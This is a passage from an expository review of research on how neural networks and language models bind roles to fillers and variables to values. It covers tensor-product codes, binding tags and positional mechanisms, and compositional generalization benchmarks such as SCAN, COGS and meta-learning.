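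The edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for. When the researchers swapped the edits, the success rate fell to between 0% and 7% for sentences with prepositional phrases, like this example, and to between 0% and 61% for sentences with relative clauses. The edits therefore depend on grammar, though word position seems to contribute in some relative clauses. This result doesn't conflict with the one for full stops, because here the researchers edited codes throughout the sentence while the model did a grammatical task.

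### "Cats-as-subject" as a single feature

Successful edits don't show that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. It could have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated vector for cats-as-object. The code for a sentence would then be a sum of atomic features, which have no parts of their own. Subtracting one feature and adding another would change the sentence just as well.

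The formula can fit such codes too, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations from the fitting. For example, the formula might be fitted to many sentences with otters as the object but none with otters as the subject. The network itself has processed both kinds of sentence, and the test is whether the formula can predict the network's code for the missing combination.

If the network binds roles and fillers systematically, its code for otters-as-subject can be worked out from its code for otters-as-object. With the same vectors as before, otters-as-object is the matrix with rows (1.6, −1.2) and (2.4, −1.8), and unbinding the object role gives otters = (2, 3). The subject vector, (0.6, 0.8), is known from other sentences, so otters-as-subject must have rows (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4). If the network instead stores each combination as an atomic feature, its code for otters-as-object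 gives no information about its code for otters-as-subject.

A score above zero isn't enough to show binding, because the decoder might guess by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the decoder was fitted without any examples of A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. At best, a decoder using elimination could place M, Q and W correctly, then guess how A, C and D fill the three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements, so it would guess correctly one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. With a single withheld pair, the baseline is 100% because only one letter and one gap are left, so the test is informative only when a list contains several withheld pairs.

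The formula did much better than this baseline for eleven of the twelve combinations of letter network and task, all except the standard transformer that interleaved letters. The formula also beat the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, although sometimes not in the first layer. In GPT-OSS it succeeded on five tasks and failed on arithmetic. When the researchers tuned the method on arithmetic problems with two withheld numbers, its best accuracy was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing by elimination.

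GPT-OSS may have separate codes for the same digit in different positions, or ten digits may be too few for the fitting to learn how a filler's code changes with its role. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The formula often succeeded only with a penalty for using more dimensions than its filler and role vectors need. Without the penalty, the formula has enough dimensions to store every pair separately. In tuning runs on three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on withheld pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%.

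To check that the penalty doesn't create the structure it is supposed to detect, McCoy and colleagues applied the procedure to two networks whose codes they had designed, one with tensor products and one with a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both when the test lists contained only familiar pairs. When the lists included withheld pairs, it fitted the tensor product network but failed completely on the other. This is good evidence that the method can't find systematic binding where there is none.

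The test concerns how a network represents combinations it was trained on. A network with role-filler codes may still fail on combinations missing from its training, as many do.

### Features with parts of their own

These results matter for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Much of this research describes a hidden code as a sum of concept vectors. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns a long list of features and reconstructs each hidden code from a few of them. The list can include both "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but as separate entries, with nothing to show that both involve the actor.

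Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined this using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Any of 77 occupations could be the subject or the object, and there were five verbs. A list with an entry for each word in each role needs 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. The tensor product needs 82 word vectors and three role vectors, and it represents the relation between the feature for "actor" as subject and the feature for "actor" as object.

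They fitted the formula to six models and used it to build an autoencoder without training one in the usual way. It reconstructed the models' codes slightly less accurately than trained autoencoders did, but captured about 96% of the variation on average. They also built subject and object probes that shared the same word vectors, and these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately.

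Zhang and McCoy based another test on activation patching, which copies a code from one run of a model into another, as in the sameness experiments. For example, copying a code from a sentence about a linguist into a sentence about an actor can change the model's answer from "actor" to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy calculated the change from the formula instead of taking it from a second run. The effects were almost identical to those of ordinary patching across layers and tokens, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models they tested.

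This agreement doesn't by itself favour tensor products over atomic features, because replacing a vector for actor-as-subject with one for linguist-as-subject would have the same effect whether or not those vectors have parts. The withheld pairs are a stronger reason to look for parts within features. They suggest that a researcher who finds a feature for "actor as subject" should check whether its vector predicts the one for "actor as object" before treating the two as unrelated. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks have truly atomic features alongside the bound pairs.

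### A symbol system, or close to one?

McCoy and colleagues relate their results to three positions on symbols. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind don't need symbols, because neural networks can explain thought and symbolic descriptions are only rough summaries of it. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, a middle position that Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or size, but that real networks match them only approximately.

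The evidence counts against the strong eliminativist claim that nothing inside a successful network corresponds to symbols in roles. The edits identify such parts, and changing them changes the model's answers as predicted. But the evidence is consistent with a milder connectionist view. The newsletter essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people are not born with classical symbol manipulation but learn it with effort, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of external symbol systems such as programs. The essay attributes the success of networks to their ability to learn irregular as well as regular structure. A short program could solve all the tasks in the DISCOVER experiments perfectly, so the experiments can't show how much a network's ability depends on symbols when a task is less regular.

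McCoy and colleagues argue against implementationalism on the grounds that their edits succeeded 90.3% of the time, while a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. This is weak evidence, because an implementationalist could blame the failures on the measurement instead of the network. The researchers may have defined the roles slightly wrong or fitted the formula poorly.

The better evidence comes from the full stops. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the model's real codes and 96% from the formula's codes, even though it had been trained only on the real ones.

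For example, suppose a decoder has learned that subjects near (1, 2) are cats and subjects near (3, 1) are dogs. In one sentence about cats, the real code puts the subject at (2.2, 1.4), which is closer to dogs, so the decoder makes a mistake. The formula always puts cats at (1, 2), so the decoder gets them right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real codes follow the symbolic pattern imperfectly, and that the decoder relies on the pattern.

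This is the most convincing explanation of the improvement. A poor fit can't explain it, because that would lower the score. But it supports only part of limitivism. The formula receives the correct words and roles for each sentence, so it removes any variation they don't explain. That variation could be noise or other information that GPT-OSS uses, such as how likely a doctor is to help a lawyer. The experiments also don't show that codes become more symbolic as networks grow or train for longer, which would test for a limit directly. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant.

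### Where the roles come from

The researchers had to supply the roles in all these experiments. For Python programs, they used 3,771 roles, such as "second letter in the list y, which is the first list defined". Such a scheme would be hard to write for an ordinary conversation or a task that nobody knows how to analyse.

Soulos and colleagues showed that a computer can sometimes find the roles itself. They studied a recurrent network that turned commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions. None of their hand-made role schemes kept more than 44% of the outputs correct, but when they trained a second network to assign the roles, 94.8% were correct. They still had to work out what the learned roles meant.

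A successful fit also doesn't prove that the network uses exactly the hypothesized roles. For example, two-way roles will perfectly fit a network that records only positions from the left, because they include those positions. The fit doesn't identify the binding method either, because Plate's convolution and several other schemes are special cases of the same formula.

The tasks were also narrow. The arithmetic problems had three numbers and two operators, and the sentences came from small artificial grammars. GPT-OSS was the only language model in which the researchers replaced the codes and tested the model's own answers. That test took more than 3,000 hours of processor time.

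DISCOVER describes the finished codes but not how a network produces them. Most of these networks have no component designed to compute a tensor product, so they must reach a similar result with other operations. The experiments also don't explain how training leads to such codes, or how later layers retrieve the right filler.

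## Who loves pie: how language models link items mentioned together

A language model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" can answer "Ann". These pairings appear only in the prompt, so the model has to record them in its activity, not its weights. When it reaches the question, it has to use "pie" to retrieve "Ann".

The role-filler edits in GPT-OSS left open how a model finds the right word again. In a transformer, this depends on attention.

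### How attention finds an earlier word

Most calculations in a transformer layer use one token's vector at a time. Attention is the step that copies information from one token to another. (For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.)

Trained matrices turn each token's vector into three more vectors, called the query, key and value. The model compares the query of the prompt's last token with the key of every token in the prompt, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Tokens with higher totals get more weight. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to update the last token's vector.

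Suppose the totals are 3 for "Ann" and 0 for "Pete", and ignore the other words. The model raises e, which is about 2.72, to the power of each total. This gives 20.1 and 1, so "Ann" gets 95% of the weight and "Pete" gets 5%. The last token receives almost exactly the information stored at "Ann", which lets the model answer.

Each set of these matrices is an attention head, and a layer has several heads that can attend to different things. In language models of this kind, a token cannot attend to later tokens. "Ann" comes before "pie" in the first sentence, so its vector there contains nothing about pie. Yet the last token's query must somehow match the key for "Ann" better than the key for "Pete".

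### Shared tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model puts matching tags on items that belong together. Their main prompts placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. On this account, Alice and France get the first tag, and Bob and Thailand get the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. The tags are vectors, which the model adds to the items' own vectors:

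vector at "France" = France + first tag  
vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + second tag

Feng and Steinhardt averaged over hundreds of prompts to estimate the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". This swapped the tags but left the countries in place. The model, LLaMA-30b, then linked Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the tags on the people, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

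Adding vectors failed for "dogs chase cats" because the sum mixed all the words together. Here each item keeps a vector at its own token, and only a tag is needed to show what it goes with. The swap also shows a modest kind of systematicity. The codes for the original and reversed pairings contain the same items and tags, so a model that can build one code has all the parts for the other.

Tags taken from one kind of prompt also work in others. In a test of the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from prompts about fruits, and 71% with tags from prompts about coloured shapes. But unlike symbols, tags can be too close together for the model to tell them apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

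In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied lists such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They found that part of the model's hidden activations records each pair's place in the list, and by editing that part they could change which item the model assigned to each box. By 2025, the prevailing view was that models retrieve linked items by position. On this view, to answer "Who loves pie?", a model locates pie in the second pair and then retrieves the person from that pair.

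### Three routes to the answer

The best evidence for this view came from prompts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of items. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the last token's vector holds just before the model fetches the answer:

- In the positional mechanism, it holds the group's place in the list. For "Who loves pie?" this is "second", and attention fetches the person from the second group.
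- In the lexical mechanism, it holds the word from the question. For "What does Ann love?" this is "Ann", and attention fetches the food that goes with Ann.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token, and attention follows the pointer there.

Reading order explains why the model needs the reflexive mechanism, which sounds circular because a model that can point to the answer seems to have found it already. In "Ann loves pie", "pie" comes after "Ann", so the vector at "pie" can include a copy of "Ann". A search for "Ann" will then find "pie", which answers "What does Ann love?"

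The same method doesn't work for "Who loves pie?" A search for "pie" would have to find a copy of "pie" in the vector at "Ann", but the model computed that vector before it processed "pie". The model can instead store a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, attention copies the pointer from the first "pie" to the second, and then to the last token, where the model can use it to fetch "Ann".

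To check this, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% after they blocked the word in the question from reading its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came later in its group, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked the word in the question from reading any item in the list. The account predicts this difference, because the "Ann" in a question already contains the name that a lexical search needs, whereas "pie" first has to collect a pointer.

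### Jam, ale or pie

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different ones:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Prompt 2 | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

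They ran the model on prompt 2 and copied the vector at the last token, in the last layer before the model fetches the answer. Then they ran the model on prompt 1 and replaced the vector at the same place with the copy. The model now searches prompt 1 for something that it was looking for in prompt 2:

| What the copied vector holds | What it leads to in prompt 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "second group" | Joe's group | jam |
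| "Ann" | Ann's group | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | the word "pie", in Pete's group | pie |
| nothing the model uses | Tim's group, as before | tea |

One of these outcomes is ambiguous. "Pie" is also the correct answer to prompt 2, so the copied vector might contain the finished answer instead of a pointer. To find out, the researchers changed prompt 2 so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in prompt 1. If the vector contained the finished answer, the model would answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no match in prompt 1. The model did not answer "cod". It did when they copied the vector from one layer later, which shows that the model can answer with a word missing from the prompt, so the vector at the earlier layer must have held a pointer.

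### Blurred positions in a long list

The researchers ran this experiment on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (weights), from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten, which included musicians with their instruments and objects in boxes. Most tasks had three items in each group.

When the list had 20 groups, position almost completely determined Gemma-2-2b's answers for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mainly the reflexive one when the answer came first in its group and the lexical one when it came last. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism indicated, so the model seems to encode these positions only approximately, for example as "around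 tenth" instead of "tenth".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a causal model, a short formula that predicts the effect of each transplant. Every group in the list gets a score:

score = positional signal + lexical signal + reflexive signal

The positional signal is a bell curve around the indicated group, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single group. The data covered all 8,000 combinations of the three indicated groups. The researchers fitted the formula to part of the data and tested it on the rest. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 against Gemma-2-2b's actual ones. The paper reports this as 95% agreement, which isn't a percentage of correct answers. A formula that always picks the group at the indicated position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from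 giving every group the same probability.

The formula also shows how a model can answer correctly even when its positional signal is blurred. Suppose the positional signal adds 2 to the score of group 10 and 1.8 to each of its neighbours. Among these three groups alone, group 10 has a probability of 38%. In an ordinary prompt, the lexical signal also indicates group 10, and if it adds another 4, the probability rises to 97%. When the researchers made two mechanisms indicate the same item, the model consistently chose it. When they removed the items that the lexical and reflexive signals referred to, the model relied on position and often picked a neighbouring group.

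A symbol system would not have this problem. If a program stores 20 pairs in a table, entry 10 is no easier to confuse with entry 11 than with entry 20, however many entries are added. In the language models, the positional signal for the middle groups got worse as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. The pattern remained when the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the same length, so longer text was not the main cause.

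With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. That is plausible, but they tested the filler on only one task with one small model.

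### Other designs, other mistakes

The mixture of mechanisms depends on how a model keeps track of word positions. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the transplants on 22 models. Thirteen encode position the same way in every layer, and the other nine, mostly newer, vary the encoding from layer to layer. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all thirteen models with the same encoding throughout, but in none of the other nine. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

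To isolate the cause, they compared small models that differed only in design. Removing position information from the layers that can attend to the whole text lowered the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds from 0.30 to 0.14. A probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list also fell, from 95% to 83%.

The two designs fail in different ways. In one test, each model had to find the entry for a four-word key among three other entries with similar keys. When the keys shared two words, the model with position information in every layer was right 85% of the time, and the other model only 57%. But when a task required all the values stored under one key, the model with position information in every layer scored 35%, and the other scored 81%. A model that relies on the words themselves handles long lists better but similar keys worse, whereas an exact lookup table would handle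 both well.

### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

Large language models arrive with these mechanisms already in place. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a similar ability develop in a small transformer with 12 layers, which they trained from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example, with one irrelevant line, is:

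b = 8  
d = 3  
q = b  
z = q  
#z:

The answer is 8, because z refers to q, q refers to b, and b is 8. The training programs had chains of one to four steps, as well as irrelevant chains that could lead the model to a wrong answer.

Training went through three stages. In the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned to answer with the number from the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works, since long chains tend to start near the top of a program. After many more steps, accuracy rose again and finally exceeded 99.9%. Five more runs from different random starts went through the same stages.

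To see how the finished model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and copied vectors from the changed run into the original one. If a copied vector made the model answer with the new digit, that vector carried the value. In the middle layers, attention copies the value from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and in the later layers the value reaches the question. One attention head took part in both the second and the third step of the chains, so the model doesn't have a separate mechanism for each step. The vectors hold a variable's name and its value in different parts. When the researchers swapped only one part, the answer changed as predicted 87% of the time for names and 92% for values.

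The model kept using its shortcut. When the answer is on the first line of a program with a chain of several steps, an early layer still moves the number straight to the end. The model uses the general method only where the shortcut would fail. As a result, on programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it was on a later line.

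The general method also worked for combinations that Wu and colleagues had kept out of training, and for chains of up to 13 steps. The result for the longest chains is weaker evidence, because a 13-step chain in a program of the usual length leaves room for only three other assignments, and so few wrong numbers to choose from. When the researchers used transplants to follow the value, they also lost track of it halfway along four-step chains, so their account of how the model follows long chains is incomplete.

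An ordinary computer would run such a program by keeping a table of all the variables and their current values. Wu and colleagues looked for such a table with probes at the end of each line, and the best probe recovered the complete table only 9% of the time. They suggest that the model tracks only the variables it needs, but a better explanation is that the table is spread out, with each value stored at its own line until it is needed to answer the question. The question comes last and attention reaches only backwards, so the model has to process the assignments without any information about which variable the question will be about.

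The experiment partly answers the demand to explain how a network comes to bind items to one another. Nobody built variables into this model, but training produced something that works much like them. The model's design does help, because attention is already a general method of looking things up by matching one vector with another, and Elman's network did not have attention. The result therefore doesn't show that any network would learn to bind variables if it saw enough programs.

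### Several facts about each person

Most of these prompts link each item to others by a single relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used short narratives with several relations, such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the vectors for the cities formed a grid. One direction encoded which person a city was linked to, by the order in which the people were introduced, and another encoded the relation between them.

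The researchers then asked the model to complete the comparison "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" When they shifted a vector along the relation direction, the model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the code along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect. So the tags can specify both a person and a relation, which a single position in a list cannot specify. A language model wrote the more natural versions of these narratives, and Dai and colleagues did not establish how far the grid extends to ordinary human writing.

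These links seem to stay where the model first read them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two objects different colours and tested how well a probe could match each object with its own colours later in the text. Within about 16 filler sentences, the probe no longer matched an object with its own colours better than with the other object's. The model apparently goes back to the earlier text when a question requires the link, instead of carrying the link forward.

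### Two links on one word

Sometimes a model has to represent more than one link at a single word. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the model Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied a trait without naming it. At the end of each sentence, a probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly. It could also read the previous character's trait quite well, from a largely separate part of the model's internal representation.

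The model made only limited use of this second part. In shorter lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bogdan and Lindsey replaced the information about Alice stored at Bob's words. This affected the model's answer when asked who came after Alice, but not when asked whether anyone is tall or what the tall character's name is. For those questions, the model relied on the information at Alice's own words, although a probe could have found the answer at Bob's.

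The limitation matters in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link "food" both to Alice preparing and to Bob consuming. If it just added "Alice", "prepares", "Bob" and "consumes" to the vector at "food", it would later add the same four words to the vector at "drinks", and neither vector would show who prepares what. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem with their example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Transformers usually avoid it because each word has its own vector, but here the vector at one word has to hold two links.

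Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on these sentences, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got them wrong. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the test, were usually right even when a sentence combined two facts. Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine the hidden codes of these two models. The two models may bind each person to an action within one vector, as a tensor product would, or store one link at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that writes out its reasoning can also avoid the problem by restating the two sentences as four, each with a single link.

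## New combinations of familiar parts: from SCAN to meta-learning

A network whose hidden code binds each item to its role seems to have what it needs to handle a new combination of items and roles, but it may still behave incorrectly. Tests on combinations held out of training became prominent again in 2017. By then, recurrent networks had become the best translation systems available, and it was no longer plausible that they couldn't handle any new sentences.

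### Thirteen words, 20,910 commands

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of commands, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A small grammar combines 13 words, such as "jump", "left", "twice" and "and", into 20,910 commands, each with one correct series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk.

They tried 180 versions of a recurrent design in which one network packs the command into a hidden code and a second network writes out the actions. An answer counted only if every action was right. These are the best scores:

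| Commands kept out of training | Best score |
|---|---|
| a random 20% | 99.8% |
| all that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| all that combine "turn left" with something else | 90.3% |
| all that combine "jump" with something else | 1.2% |

When the researchers trained one of their best networks on only 4% of the commands, it still got about 93% of the others right. But this random test is easier than it looks. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training data, alone or inside a longer command, about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the test requires only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense.

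In the length test, the networks often stopped too early. When the researchers forced the best network to write the correct number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%, so stopping early explained only some of its errors.

The "jump" test is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the network saw "jump" only on its own, but it saw the other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". Anyone who understands these commands should also understand "jump twice", but even the best network almost never interpreted such new combinations correctly.

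### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" didn't

The two commands differ in how often their actions appear in the training answers. The network had seen the command "turn left" only by itself, but it had often written the action "turn left" as part of a longer series, because commands such as "walk left" mean turn left, then walk. It had written the action "jump" only as the complete answer to a one-word command. Phillips's network had the same trouble with Vivian. It could not give her name as an answer when she was in a position she had never occupied in training.

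The hidden codes differ too. Lake and Baroni measured how similar the codes for different commands were, on a scale where 1 means the codes point in the same direction. The closest commands to "run" were "look", at 0.73, and "walk", at 0.65. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. In the random test, where "jump" appeared in all kinds of commands, its code was near those of the other verbs. So whether the network represents "jump" like the other verbs depends on the commands it is trained on.

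The score for "turn left" is good, but some of the errors are odd. The network the researchers examined handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

Adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data helps gradually. With eight such commands in training, the best network got 38% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88%. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, found that networks also needed such practice to combine words they already knew well. A network could follow "jump around right" after many examples of other verbs with "around right", but it could not work out "around right" from learning "around" and "right" separately.

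### High scores from word-by-word translation

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that a high score on SCAN is weak evidence of composition. Most commands can be translated piece by piece, so a network can do well by going through the command in order and writing the actions for each piece. To show this, they removed the connections that feed the actions already written back into the network. The simplified network scored 92% on the "turn left" test, compared with 81% for the full version.

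They then reversed the task, so that the network received the actions and had to write a command that produces them. To do this, the network must keep track of what it has already written. After writing one part of the command, it must continue with "and" if that part is carried out first, or "after" if it is carried out second. On a random test of the reversed task, the simplified network scored 61% and the full one 99.8%.

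But the shortcut does not work on the "jump" test. With better training, the best network reached 12.5% on it, and in the reversed task every network scored close to zero. The objection therefore weakens the good results on SCAN but not the worst one.

### The hedgehog as object

SCAN commands barely resemble sentences. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on English sentences, which they have to translate into logical formulas that state who did what. The test sentences differ from the training sentences in 21 ways. One is the "otter" case from Hadley's discussion. As McCoy and colleagues describe it, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object.

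Kim and Linzen found that new structures were harder for networks than familiar words in new positions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains why the two differ so much. To put "hedgehog" in the object position, the network only has to fill a fixed template with another word. But if phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, the network can interpret one as a subject only by building a sentence structure that did not occur in training.

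Almost no network made any progress on this second kind of test. The networks have to produce formulas in one particular notation, and *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that three incidental details of that notation had a large effect on their scores. Some of the errors may therefore come from the notation and not from a failure to work out who did what, so the low scores are weaker evidence than they first seemed that networks can't compute the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

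### Good codes, bad answers

These failures are puzzling given the evidence that trained networks have role-filler codes. Soulos and colleagues even found such codes in a recurrent network trained on SCAN. If a network represents "hedgehog" and "subject" as separate components that it multiplies together, it should also be able to multiply "hedgehog" with "object".

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for the combinations in its training data. The networks in their experiments were trained even on the combinations withheld from the formula, so training could have adjusted each code separately until they all fitted the pattern.

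They explain this with a thought experiment about word2vec, the method behind the king and queen example. Suppose that king − man + woman equals queen. If the vectors are (9, 1) for king, (1, 1) for man and (1, 2) for woman, the vector for queen must be (9, 2). But word2vec is a lookup table with an independent entry for every word, so it doesn't compute the entry for queen from the other three. The entry reaches (9, 2) only because training on sentences with "queen" moves it there. Without those sentences, it stays at its random starting value, such as (−3, 5), even though the vectors for all the other words still follow the pattern.

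McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the explanation applies to networks that read whole sentences, which are more complicated than lookup tables. The isolated code for "jump" in SCAN fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because two codes can have a low overall similarity and still share a small component that marks both as verbs.

The other possibility, which Vegner and colleagues raised, is that the code is sound but a later component can't use it. The network that encodes a command might correctly give "jump" the role of "action to repeat", while the network that writes the actions has never had to produce a jump in the middle of a series. The two explanations need different fixes. A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the code for "jump twice" matches what the formula predicts from "jump" and "twice". If it does, the fault is in the later component.

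### Practising on invented languages

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) distinguishes three ways researchers have improved these results. They have built special architectures, trained ordinary networks on very large amounts of text, and used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it becomes good at learning. Lake and Baroni had already suggested meta-learning at the end of their paper on SCAN.

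They carried it out in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a small transformer on a long series of invented languages. Some words in each language name colours, and others are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The training program packs the examples for one language and a question about it into a single string. In a shortened form, such a string might be:

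kiki blicket | dax → red | fep → blue | kiki → green | dax blicket → red red red | fep blicket → blue blue blue

The question comes first, followed by the examples. "Blicket" means that the colour before it appears three times, so the correct answer is green green green. A full item has 14 examples, four colour words and three functions.

In the next string, the words have new meanings. "Dax" may now be the function that swaps two colours. Storing the meaning of "dax" in the weights therefore doesn't help, and the network has to get it from the examples each time, much as a language model has to get from the prompt who loves pie. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network handles a new language only by reading its examples.

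In SCAN, the network had trained on thousands of commands and had seen one verb only on its own. In meta-learning, every word is new in every item, so the network has practised using unfamiliar words thousands of times. According to *From Frege to chatGPT*, one way to read the result is that networks can pass the tests we use for people without generalising far beyond their training data.

The main comparison with people used three functions, which the participants and the network saw as invented words. "Thrice" repeats the colour before it three times, "after" swaps the parts on its two sides, and "surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. Like "jump" in SCAN, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the question then combined it with the functions. People did this without any practice on similar languages.

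Lake and Baroni concluded that networks can achieve human-like systematicity if their training rewards it, and that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some versions of their network also learned from people's answers, including their typical mistakes, while another version, called the algebraic model, learned only from correct answers.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports the comparison with people in a different task. A network trained by meta-learning handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it also did better when similar examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

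### Red, yellow and the wrong answer

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the algebraic model on 100 randomly generated questions of the same kind, using the same examples and three functions as in the comparison with people. They tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The model answered 51 correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One of the questions that it got right only sometimes is, in English words, "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". "Red surround yellow" gives red yellow red, "yellow thrice" gives yellow yellow yellow, and "after" puts the second part first:

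yellow yellow yellow red yellow red

Across all assignments, the model gave the intended answer 46% of the time. The question has no brackets, so some of the other answers fit a different grouping of the words. Counting these as correct raises the score to 70%, and the remaining answers fit no grouping. Yet in the same languages the model could answer "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which differs from the original question only in the first word.

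The score also depended on which colour had appeared only by itself in the examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The choice of colour should make no difference to a system that applies a rule to any colour. Lake suggested to the two researchers that the order of the examples might be the cause, so they shuffled them. The scores rose to between 41% and 76%, which shows that the order was part of the problem, but the remaining spread shows that the model is also sensitive to something else that shouldn't matter.

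They then changed the meaning of "thrice". In training, functions had always produced two to eight colours. The model learned rules that repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably for longer outputs. It could not learn to produce a colour nine times or only once, even when the answers were among its examples and it only had to copy them.

The failure at nine is not very surprising, because the network had never had to write nine colours, and Lake and Baroni had said they expected success only on problems like those in training. The failure at one is stranger, because a rule that leaves its input unchanged is the simplest rule there is. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new models without any rules that produce exactly four colours. These models could handle rules that produce fewer or more colours but were unreliable on four, so the problem also occurs in the middle of the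 range.

### How new were the test languages?

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) looked at the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network. If we ignore which word names which colour or function, 179 of them used a set of rules that had already occurred in training. A network could do well on these by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out the new labels.

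The network did worst on a language with one function that means "twice" and another that means "thrice", getting 41% of the questions right. The function for "twice" appeared in only one example, in combination with "thrice", and the network kept treating "twice" as "thrice", even though two different words probably mean different things.

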